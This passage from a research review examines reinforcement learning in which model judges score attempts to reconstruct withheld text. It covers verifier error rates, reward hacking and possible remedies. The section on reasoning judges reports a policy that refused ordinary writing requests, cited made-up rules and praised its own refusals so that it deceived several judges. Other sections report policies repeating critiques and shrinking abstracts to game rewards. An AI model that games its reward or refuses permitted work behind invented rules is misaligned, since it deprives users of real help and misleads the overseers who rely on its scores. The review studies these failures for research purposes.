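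A control with an uninformative reward would also help. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised an older Qwen mathematics model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. The RLPT results on Llama are therefore somewhat reassuring, but their only mathematics test is OlympiadBench, on which Llama gained 1.5 points. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports this sort of control for a related prediction task, in which rewarding output only for being well formed raised a score from 13.0 to just 15.1.

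### Small models trained to check answers

RLPT's judge works from a prompt, but developers can also train a model specifically to compare answers with references. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *General-Reasoner* because checking every answer with a leading model such as Gemini would have cost too much. They collected about 230,000 questions with short answers from the web, had Gemini 2.0 Flash write eight solutions to each, and recorded its verdicts on those solutions. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, General-Verifier, to reproduce the verdicts. It takes the question, the reference and the policy's final answer as input, and outputs brief reasoning followed by true or false. For example, it accepts "4.9 N·m" as a match for the reference "4.9 J", while a rule-based checker rejected it.

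On 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct, General-Verifier agreed 78.7% of the time and the rule-based checker 22.2%. A verifier that accepted everything would score 100% on this test, so the figures don't measure how often General-Verifier accepts wrong answers.

The effect on training was much smaller than the gap in agreement. After 120 steps, Qwen3-4B scored 60.1 on MMLU-Pro with General-Verifier and 58.1 with rules, and on mathematics it scored 50.4 and 50.0. Ma and colleagues also subtracted up to 0.5 from the reward for a correct answer if its length differed from the reference's, so the reward didn't depend on meaning alone. That hardly matters for an answer like "4.9 J", but it would penalize a correct summary of a withheld paragraph for being short.

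### Do judges accept too much or too little?

A judge makes a *false acceptance* when it accepts an attempt that doesn't match, and a *false rejection* when it rejects one that does. The usual summary is that general-purpose models accept too many wrong answers and specialised verifiers reject valid variants. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), who are not the Tencent group, tested this in *VerifyBench* on about 4,000 expert-level science and mathematics questions. The table shows overall accuracy, then recall, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepted.

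| Verifier | Mathematics | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-9B, specialised | 83.0 / 54.1 | 96.3 / 94.5 | 90.0 / 91.1 | 93.8 / 92.8 | 91.0 / 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general | 78.2 / 92.0 | 89.5 / 82.2 | 68.7 / 83.0 | 86.7 / 98.2 | 83.5 / 93.7 |

The totals fit the summary, but most of the pattern comes from mathematics. In chemistry and biology, the specialised verifier was more accurate and accepted more of the correct answers.

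*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern on mathematical answers that rules had already rejected. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, rejected far more correct answers than General-Verifier, a specialised one. General-Verifier accepted 86% of the correct answers, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct. Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 51% of the correct answers, and 84% of the answers it accepted were correct.

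Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker errs towards accepting or rejecting depends on what it tests and who built it, though they find that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting. In one experiment by Cai and colleagues, a model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. But in another experiment, a mathematical reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. Nearly all this evidence comes from answers with a definite form. Both error rates could well be higher for prose, which has far more valid variants and more ways to be slightly wrong.

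### What each mistake does to training

Suppose a judge scores attempts A, B and C. If it mistakenly rejects A, all three get zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group and the computation spent on it is wasted. If it accepts A but also mistakenly accepts B, the advantages are +0.71 for A and B and −1.41 for C, so the update trains the policy towards B's reversed claim as strongly as towards A's true one.

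Over many attempts, the effect of random mistakes is easy to calculate. Let *r\** be 1 for an attempt that truly matches and 0 for one that doesn't, and let *r* be the judge's verdict. With a false-acceptance rate α and a false-rejection rate β, the average verdict is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \alpha + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\, r^*$$

Subtracting the group's average removes the constant α and leaves the true signal multiplied by J = 1 − α − β. J is 0.50 for Cai and colleagues' model verifier and 0.90 for their rule-based checker. Learning slows as J shrinks, stops at zero, and goes in the wrong direction below zero. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the size of the updates again, so the formula is only approximate for GRPO.

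Models can learn even when many of their rewards are randomly wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9 without errors. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed. False acceptances seem to do more damage than the formula predicts. When Rad and colleagues held J at 0.3 in code generation, the policy scored 16.0 with mostly false rejections and 14.6 with mostly false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

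False acceptances matter more in reconstruction because so few attempts are right. If 10% of attempts truly match and a judge has the error rates that Cai and colleagues measured, it will accept about 39% of attempts, and nearly four in five of those will be wrong. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over many groups, but if the wrongly accepted attempts share a feature that the policy can reproduce, training will make that feature more common and the judge will keep rewarding it.

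Repeated false rejections can distort training too. In work by Xu and colleagues, correcting a rule-based checker's false rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. Policies also learn to avoid whatever a checker rejects, and one switched to Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. A judge of prose that often rejected distant paraphrases could teach the policy to stay close to the original wording, so that a reward meant to measure content would partly measure word overlap.

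### The cost of a verdict on every attempt

RLPT makes eight attempts per prompt. If its batch size of 512 counts prompts, every update requires 4,096 judgements. Each judgement takes fairly little compute, because the judge reads a few sentences and writes a single line, while the policy may write up to 8,192 tokens. But the judge also needs its own memory, which Zhou and colleagues give as one reason for using a likelihood reward.

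Letting the judge reason first makes it slower. Limiting its output saves time, but when *VerifyBench* allowed only eight tokens, several reasoning models and General-Verifier returned no valid verdicts.

Each question adds calls to the interpreter and the judge. With one gist question and one detail question, each attempt needs two answers from the interpreter and two grades from the judge. Across Zhao and colleagues' experiments, sampling and scoring the attempts took 755 GPU-hours, while the DPO updates took 229. The 755 hours include generating the attempts, which all the rewards except a likelihood reward would also require.

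For mathematics, a hybrid check avoids many calls to the model judge. Huang and colleagues accepted any answer that passed a rule-based check and sent only the rest to a model. This raised the average score on mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3 and added 25.7% to the training time. The same method would avoid few calls for prose, because the obvious rule is an exact match and almost no attempt would pass it.

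Using a smaller judge is the other way to reduce compute, but it may produce a worse policy. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter verifier levelled off at a reward of 0.704, while one trained with a 30-billion-parameter verifier reached 0.871. A more accurate judge doesn't always produce a better policy, though. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, which raised its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. The policy trained with it scored 55.6, compared with 57.3 for the policy trained with the original verifier, because the first policy had found wrong answers that the fine-tuned verifier accepted.

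## What goes wrong when a model is trained to satisfy a judge?

If a policy can repeat a mistake that its judge keeps accepting, its reward can keep rising while its writing stops improving or gets worse.

### Critiques that multiplied, then repeated themselves

The closest case to reconstruction comes from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, in which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to criticize two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. Rewarding only the choice teaches a model little about criticism, since a guess is right half the time. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques with 26% of its correct choices. The researchers therefore also rewarded the models for matching a human-written critique that was hidden from them. A judge model extracted and compared the arguments in both critiques.

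Here recall is the share of the person's arguments that the model also made, and precision is the share of the model's arguments that the person also made. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, recall with the best judge gave the right verdict on 46, one more than the best version of F1. But training with recall as the reward taught the model to write too many criticisms, and its benchmark scores fell as its reward rose. Recall doesn't penalize wrong arguments, so adding more can raise the score but never lower it. For example, an attempt at the drug-trial sentence that listed wider arteries, a slower heart and thinner blood as causes would have perfect recall.

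F1 penalizes surplus arguments, and it worked better at first. Rewarding F1 along with the correct choice beat rewarding the choice alone for both models the group tested. In longer runs, though, the model began repeating identical criticisms, and its responses became very long. It also chose the better response less often, even as the reward for its critiques rose.

The group gives no figures for either failure and doesn't explain why repetition raised the reward. It could have done so if the judge counted each repeat as a new match. Suppose the person made two arguments and the model makes four, one of which matches. Recall is 0.5, precision is 0.25 and F1 is 0.33. If the model repeats the matching argument five more times and the judge counts every copy, precision rises to 6/9 and F1 to 0.57. The group's reward required an F1 above 0.5, so the model would earn it only by repeating the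 argument. BLEU's clipping rule prevents this kind of double counting, but a judge has no such rule unless its prompt includes one.

### An abstract in one sentence

A policy can also exploit a judge by writing less. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic documents under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model's output can reveal about any single training record. Their generator received eight attributes of a biology paper, such as research area and organism studied, and wrote an abstract to fit. A language model then extracted the same attributes from the abstract, and the reward was the share that matched the originals.

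Reinforcement learning raised that share but sharply lowered the abstracts' score on MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of real texts. The group's example is a one-sentence abstract about memory in fruit-fly larvae. It matched all eight attributes, although real abstracts in the dataset average about 300 tokens.

Part of the problem is that no attribute required any methods or results. The model reading the abstract also scored leniently. One attribute concerned the kind of sample the study relied on, which is not in the sentence, so the model must have inferred it. The question-answering judge described earlier has both weaknesses.

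### When two judges disagree more and more

Studies of rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one, have measured this process most closely. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. Some runs used a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies graded the answers separately, and their grades did not affect training.

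Every 25 steps, the group calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three outside graders judged unmet. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

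The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the judge accepted an answer with only some of them. Attempt D, which has the drug lowering blood pressure by slowing the heart, could pass in this way.
- In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer had left unsaid. Attempt C, which says only that the drug had an effect, leaves plenty for a judge to fill in.
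- In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or an answer that was merely on the right topic.

Even the strong judge didn't guarantee better answers. Outside graders preferred the trained policy's medical answers to the untrained model's on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but they preferred the untrained model's on 78% when they compared the same answers without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by about one point, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by nearly three. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% depended on whether it was correct or left something out. Asking a judge only whether an attempt covers the withheld text would create the same imbalance.

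*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split with Qwen3-8B. On unfamiliar medical questions, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Consistent generosity by the training judge can't explain this divergence, because it would have kept the gap between the two scores constant.

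### What policies learned from reasoning judges

Liu and colleagues tested whether judges work better when they reason before scoring an answer. They treated the scores of one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the truth and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, which ran from 0 to 9. Some judges reasoned first and others scored immediately. Each judge then supplied the GRPO reward for training policies to follow general instructions, with no reference text to compare answers against.

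The policies exploited every non-reasoning judge, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and most eventually received close to the judge's maximum score. With a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b's ratings still fell, but later. With reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's ratings rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

The group read 100 outputs from a Llama policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same deception throughout, although the scores had suggested that reasoning solved the problem. The policy refused the user's request (in one case, for an essay about habits), cited a made-up rule against it, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. The group rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b to target this pattern, but the model still failed to detect it.

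The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had not been used in the experiment. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's output to a baseline model's about 90% of the time. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter model that was refusing to write, therefore ranked above Gemini 2.5, which scored 85%.

The reasoning judges had this effect only if they had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained without that reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet the policies trained on it ended with poor ratings. One possible explanation is that judges that copied the larger model's reasoning also copied its blind spots, so the same outputs could mislead both.

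### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

A judge can have many blind spots, and a policy may exploit only one or two. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a paper from November, show that a measurement made before training can often identify the first. GRPO can reinforce a trick only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates:

$$\text{exposure} = \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

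Here *p̂* is how often the starting policy produces the trick, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. Training used 256 responses per step. A trick that the policy produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time would earn about six rewards per step. A trick produced 0.3% of the time and accepted 90% of the time would earn about 0.7. The first should become dominant, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

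The group trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using seven judges that compared each response with a reference answer. They tracked 14 known kinds of empty or meaningless response. The untrained policy almost never produced these (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the group introduced them at different rates during a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

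Exploitation became established in 12 of the 36 main runs. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. In six further runs, the group planted just two tricks, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors alone gave different predictions of which would come first. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six, and also in three of four runs in which a rule blocked one of the tricks.

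Once one trick appears in most of the outputs, another that the judge accepts more often can replace it, and the method can't predict this later change. In the three runs without planted tricks, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps, so the method has not yet predicted a loophole that a policy found on its own.

A judge's general accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. The group tested the fine-tuned verifier that a policy had exploited in Huang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, along with the model it was fine-tuned from. The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and the original model in only one.

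All the exploitation happened on hard problems. If the judge accepts only one response in a group of eight, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, but if the judge accepts six, each gets only +0.58. Tricking the judge is therefore rewarded most on problems where honest attempts usually fail, and honest attempts to reconstruct a withheld sentence will often fail.

A policy can take a long time to find some of a judge's blind spots. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge. Gupta and Joshi report that policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of the eight biases and never exploited the other two. A short trial run can therefore look safe even if the policy would exploit the judge in a longer one.

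### Which remedies have evidence?

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against false acceptances that a model could exploit during reinforcement learning. Each study covered one task or a few models.

**Using separate judges for training and evaluation** doesn't prevent exploitation, but it can reveal when to stop training, as it did in both rubric studies. He-Yueya and colleagues also separate the two roles in GIANTS. This approach can fail when the same outputs fool both judges, as the refusals did with gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Adding more judges may help less than expected. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar errors that they were worth about two independent votes. People reading a small sample of outputs would have spotted the refusals at once.

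Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the outside graders' scores.

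A stronger judge clearly reduced false credit in the rubric experiments. The evidence for reasoning judges is much less encouraging, because their apparent gains were measured by an evaluator that the policy had also learned to fool. Giving non-reasoning judges rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b made them agree more with that model but didn't stop the policy from exploiting them.

Liu and colleagues found that penalizing the policy for drifting from its original version didn't prevent exploitation either. The evidence on length penalties is less direct. A limit on excess length would have discouraged the repeated critiques but not the one-sentence abstract. Ma and colleagues' penalty for differing from the reference's length should discourage both, though it would also penalize concise paraphrases.

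One remedy is to add a check for a trick that models are known to use. In the critique study, Wang and colleagues told the judge to look for repeated arguments before measuring similarity, but they don't report how well this worked. In *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), agents work with simulated phone apps, and a judge compares the messages they send with reference messages. During training, one model filled its messages with increasingly complex code until the judge accepted wrong answers. The group added a general check on style and says that this stopped the problem, but gives no figures.

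Such patches may delay exploitation only briefly. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick that had dominated an earlier run, a different one replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 to 20 steps later than before. Retraining the judge has worked better. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, fine-tuning a judge on the tricks that fooled it cut its average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But a new search still found tricks that the retrained judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

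Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, leaving out the same ones for every answer to a prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing on the many steps where that criterion is ignored. The table shows the stronger judge's average score late in training.

| Qwen3 model | Medical: all criteria | 30% ignored | 50% ignored | Science: all criteria | 30% ignored | 50% ignored |
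|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The scores still fell from their peaks, by 16 to 18 points for the 8B model on science questions, so the method slows exploitation but doesn't stop it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines a related weakness in rewards that add criteria together. An answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. One alternative is to give credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. An attempt at the drug-trial sentence would then earn nothing for mentioning arteries if it said blood pressure rose.

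**Mixing in another kind of training signal can help.** Hu and colleagues have good evidence for this. Before reinforcement learning, they had the generator write several abstracts for each set of attributes and kept the one that matched best. They then trained it on the reward and on SFT with these abstracts at the same time, gradually reducing the weight of the SFT. The model followed the attributes about as well as one trained on the reward alone, and its MAUVE score stayed high. The SFT examples were full abstracts, so they supplied the length and style that the reward had left out. But not every mixture works. The critique reward combined similarity with choosing the better response, and the model still learned to repeat itself.

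### How much of this applies to reconstructed prose?

The rubric experiments and the reasoning-judge study had no original text for comparison. An original should make some tricks harder, since a refusal that praises itself doesn't mean the same as a sentence about arteries. But a reference isn't enough by itself, because the mathematics judges and the judge in *Gaia2* had one and were still fooled. The largest mathematics judge, with 35 billion parameters, rejected nearly all the meaningless responses but accepted one kind on 85% of problems.

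A policy trained to reconstruct prose may be more likely to drift towards safe generalities than towards gibberish, which is easier to notice. By the exposure formula, a response that the policy writes once in 10,000 tries and the judge always accepts has an exposure of 0.0001. If 30% of the attempts at withheld sentences are vague and the judge accepts a tenth of those, their exposure is 0.03, or 300 times as high. These prose figures are invented, but fluent models frequently write vague and half-right sentences, and the rubric experiments show that judges often accept them.

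That would also be harder to notice, since no simple program can check a judge's verdicts on prose. A partial substitute would be to show the judge each attempt paired with a sentence withheld from a different document on the same topic. If the judge accepts more of these mismatched pairs as training goes on, the policy is learning to write sentences that the judge would accept as a match for almost any original.

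## Do skills learned by reconstruction carry over to open-ended work?

Few people need a model that can reconstruct existing text, so training on this task is worthwhile mainly if the model also gets better at other things, such as drawing conclusions, planning an argument or writing well. Researchers call this *transfer*, and they test it in three ways that differ considerably in what they can prove.

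Some tests of transfer keep the task and change the subject. For example, a policy might train on papers about language and then predict the ideas in biology papers. The prompt, the format and usually the judge stay the same, so the policy can do well partly because it has learned what that judge rewards.

Some researchers use benchmarks with checkable answers, as the Tencent group did when it tested RLPT on science and mathematics questions. Fluent writing doesn't help when a program checks the final answer. But scores can rise for trivial reasons, such as presenting answers in the expected format, and some Qwen models have improved at mathematics even after training on random rewards.

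The most relevant test is to have people judge open-ended work, since that is the kind of work most users want help with. Careful reading takes time, so these tests usually involve a few dozen texts, and the researchers often do the reading.

### Predicting a paper's insight from two earlier papers

GIANTS, by He-Yueya and colleagues, is the fullest test of the first kind. The policy reads summaries of two earlier papers, the *parents*, and predicts an insight that a later paper reached by combining them. In their example, one parent shows that deep neural networks can predict promising actions, and the other shows that a program can improve by playing against itself. The later paper, on AlphaGo, combined these ideas to play Go.

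The group collected 17,839 papers with at least two citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each paper, picked two of its references as parents, summarised them, and explained what their combination had made possible. Gemini 3 Pro then rewrote the explanation to remove any mention of the later paper, and this version became the withheld text.

The policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained on 10,335 computational-linguistics papers from before July 2023. The test set contained 7,504 later papers from eight fields: computer science, economics, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, quantitative biology, quantitative finance and statistics. For 5,294 of these, neither parent had appeared in training.

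Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the reward, a similarity rating from 1 to 10. Its prompt rules out credit for a shared topic alone and asks it to compare the mechanism, the causal logic and the main contribution. A 5 or 6 means partial overlap with at least one core mechanism missing, and a 7 or 8 means a strong match. GRPO ran for 400 steps with eight attempts per prompt. For comparison, the group gave the same base model two forms of SFT, one on the insights alone and one that added a chain of thought, written by Gemini 3 Pro, leading up to each insight. Gemini 3 Pro also gave the final ratings:

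| Model | All test papers | Unseen parents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.43 | 4.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.65 | 4.78 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 4.75 | 4.87 |
| SFT | 5.01 | 5.10 |
| SFT with reasoning | 5.05 | 5.11 |
| GIANTS-4B | 5.97 | 6.11 |

The paper emphasises a 34% relative gain over Gemini 3 Pro, which comes from the right-hand column. Gemini 3 Pro is a weak baseline here because it scored below the untrained 4-billion-parameter model. Percentages also mean little on a scale that starts at 1. GIANTS-4B scored 1.24 points higher than the untrained model and 1.00 point higher than the better SFT version, but its average is still around the level described in the prompt as partial overlap.

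The lead over SFT is the more useful result because both methods learned from the same withheld texts, a comparison RLPT did not include. The SFT runs made ten passes through the data but used the same low learning rate as the reinforcement learning, so better-tuned SFT might close some of the gap.

### What did GIANTS-4B learn?

The improvement extended well beyond the training field. He-Yueya and colleagues report results for 16 subject groups, nine of them within computer science. The average rating rose by 1.00 in computational linguistics and by more than that in 12 of the other 15 groups. It rose by 1.48 in quantitative biology and by 0.81 in economics, the smallest gain of any group.

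That could mean the policy learned a general way of combining ideas, or that it learned how Gemini phrases the link between two papers. The phrasing would carry over just as evenly across fields, because the same Gemini prompts produced the withheld text in all of them. Phrasing can't be the whole explanation, since SFT also teaches it and gained only about 0.3 points. But reinforcement learning can also teach the policy what scores well with a Gemini judge, which SFT can't.

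The withheld text also need not be the "core insight" the group describes, because Gemini's prompt allowed the link between the parents to be a technique or a design choice rather than the later paper's main idea. A high rating therefore means that the policy came close to Gemini's account of one connection, which the later paper's authors might not have singled out.

Results from other judges offer some reassurance. Qwen3-14B also ranked GIANTS-4B first, though by a smaller margin, and three more judges ranked it first on the papers with unseen parents. However, Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, so it isn't fully independent.

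Two doctoral students in computer science rated 60 attempts, half from the untrained model and half from GIANTS-4B, the trained one. The rank correlation between their average ratings and Gemini 3 Pro's was 0.761. The students rated GIANTS-4B's attempt closer to the withheld insight in 89.7% of untied pairs, compared with 71.4% for Gemini. Because half the attempts came from the trained model, their agreement with Gemini is better evidence against reward hacking than agreement on a fixed set of other models' texts, although the sample is only 30 pairs.

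An idea that resembles a known insight isn't necessarily good. The evidence on quality is more limited, and nobody carried out any of the proposed research. In a second study, the two students compared 15 pairs of ideas and found GIANTS-4B's clearer and about as complex to carry out. The group also used SciJudge-30B, a model from *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained on citation data to predict which of two abstracts will have more impact. The group discarded verdicts that changed when the order of the two ideas was swapped. In the remaining comparisons, SciJudge ranked GIANTS-4B's idea above the untrained model's 68% of the time. SciJudge was trained on abstracts but here compared short statements of ideas, so its rankings may partly reflect how finished the statements sound.

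A related test measured transfer in the opposite direction, from open-ended work to reconstruction. SciThinker-4B, from the same work as SciJudge, was trained to propose high-impact follow-ups to a single paper. Even with both parent papers in its prompt, it matched the withheld insights much less closely than GIANTS-4B did. Training on open-ended ideas evidently transferred poorly to reconstruction, which is a reason not to assume that training on reconstruction transfers well to open-ended work.

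Memorization is another possible source of the gain. The July 2023 split keeps the test papers out of the reinforcement learning, but not out of Qwen3-4B's original training. The Qwen3 models came out in 2025, and the group gives no date for the end of their training data, so that data may include many of the test papers. The model scored only 4.75 before reinforcement learning, but training on reconstruction can draw out memorized text that a model wouldn't otherwise produce. The test set runs to January 2026, so the group could easily check for this by comparing the gains on papers from before and after Qwen3's release, but it breaks down its results by field and not by date.

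*IdeaScientist* (Diab, Yih and Dong, 2026) also uses dated papers, but to test complete research proposals. The system may consult only literature from before a cutoff, and the paper measures how closely its proposals align with the directions of 15,000 later papers by human researchers. With Qwen3.6-27B as the base model, the system beat the strongest open-source rival by 14.0%, mainly on novelty. The base model may still know work published after the cutoff, so the same question about memory arises.

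### Choosing the missing passage from a list

Golden Goose replaces judging with multiple choice. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5 choose which passages to mask in worked solutions, textbook answers and web pages, and write the wrong options. A heavily trained model failed every attempt on over 83% of the free-form mathematics items. When it had nine options to choose from, it had both successes and failures on over 70% of items.

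The group built about 700,000 such questions in mathematics, programming and science. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 333 steps on a standard collection of problems with checkable answers, by which point it had stopped improving much. They then continued training in two separate runs, one on the same collection and one with the masked passages added.

| Test | Before training | After 333 steps | Same problems, 156 more steps | Masked passages added, 270 more steps |
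|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (6 tests) | 68.2 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 73.8 |
| Programming (6 tests) | 42.6 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 60.3 | 64.4 | 62.9 | 66.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 72.4 | 76.1 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| Logic puzzles | 34.0 | 80.1 | 81.1 | 81.3 |

The second continuation had more steps, but extra steps on the old problems were already lowering mathematics and science scores on balance. In a separate experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the group trained both versions for the same 1,100 GPU-hours. Science scores rose by 3.5 points with the masked passages and 0.1 without them, while mathematics scores rose by 2.7 points with them and 0.6 without.

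Most of these benchmarks aren't multiple choice, so the policy learned more than how to pick from a list. However, it also trained on ordinary problems throughout, which kept it used to producing its own answers. The experiment therefore shows that adding masked passages is useful, but not that training on them alone would transfer to other formats. Lu and colleagues also see the logic puzzle results as a sign of broader reasoning, but the lead there over training on the old problems is only 0.2 points.

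A cybersecurity experiment comes closer to testing masked text by itself, because its training mixture had no standard problems. Researchers made 180,000 questions from web pages and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on them for 100 steps. The model's average on three security benchmarks rose from 74.6 to 79.0. The largest gain, more than 10 points, was on CTI-MCQ, which is multiple-choice like the training questions. Scores on the other two benchmarks rose by 2.3 and 0.7 points.

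### Predicting a single token exactly

In reinforcement pre-training (RPT), Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) kept exact matching but withheld only the next token of a document. The policy reasons at length and then predicts that token. The reward is 1 if the prediction is identical to the beginning of the true continuation and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise. The policy may predict several tokens, but this does not increase its reward. RLPT's prefix rule also accepts the opening of the continuation, but requires only the same meaning.

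When the target is a single token, exact matches are common enough for the policy to learn from them. Many tokens are too easy to require reasoning, so the group kept only those for which a small model's predictions were uncertain. All the training text came from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions.

The policy, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, correctly predicted 20.4% of the hardest group of tokens when it answered directly, but only 1.4% when it reasoned first. After RPT, it reached 23.8% with reasoning. The training thus turned reasoning from a serious handicap into a modest help, whereas Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that reasoning about long withheld answers mostly disappeared.

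The training transferred somewhat beyond mathematics. On two multiple-choice tests, scores with reasoning rose from 36.1 to 39.0 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and from 68.9 to 71.1 on MMLU-Pro. RPT also gave a better starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning. On 200 held-out problems, further training raised the RPT model's score from 56.3 to 58.3 and the original model's from 51.2 to 52.7. The RPT model had nearly all of its final lead before the further training began, so RPT didn't make the model learn noticeably faster.

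The group also trained the original model to predict the same text in the usual way, and its score dropped sharply to 10.7. The text contained plain solutions without the long reasoning this model had learned to produce, so the training probably weakened its habit of reasoning at length. RPT's advantage might be smaller against a more careful SFT baseline.

Even with a one-token target, a model that predicts "reduced" earns nothing if the author wrote "lowered". This matters less in mathematical text, because symbols and numbers have fewer synonyms, but on general prose the method would often reward guessing the author's wording.

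### Putting paragraphs back in order

The reordering task in *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* removes two to eight paragraphs from a long document for the policy to put back. The training documents were books, papers and code, and averaged 49,000 tokens. The researchers began with two gaps per document and gradually increased the number.

They tested two models on RULER, a set of mostly artificial tasks such as following a chain of variables through a very long text. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 58.8 to 67.1, and a Qwen2.5 7B model's rose from 68.9 to 72.2. With about twice as many documents, the Qwen gain reached nearly 10 points. Much of Llama's improvement came from the variable-tracking task, where its score rose from 54.0 to 77.2 with 64,000 tokens of text. Its accuracy on RULER's question-answering tasks, averaged over the three lengths, rose only from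 58.3 to 61.2.

That pattern is consistent with the model having learned a fairly specific skill. Reordering gives practice at finding related passages that are far apart, which variable tracking also requires. Answering a question about what a passage means depends less on that skill.

The closest comparison was with SFT on 46,000 questions and answers that a stronger model had written about long documents. On LongBench v2, a more realistic test, reordering scored slightly higher than SFT for Qwen (33.8 against 33.2) and slightly lower for Llama (30.4 against 31.2). Matching SFT is a respectable result because reordering needs no stronger model and used 14,000 documents, but the two methods used different training data. Training the models to predict the same long documents token by token made their performance significantly worse. The researchers suggest that plain text had disrupted the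 models' ability to follow instructions, which would be much the same problem as in the RPT comparison.

### What does a policy miss by selecting?

Selection does have one advantage. It can directly test whether the policy can tell a claim from its reversal, with no judge to make mistakes. Suppose a multiple-choice version of the drug-trial passage offers the original sentence and B, the near-copy that reverses its claim. The two share most of their words, so the policy has to work out from the rest of the report whether blood pressure went down. Overlap scores and embeddings handle this contrast badly.

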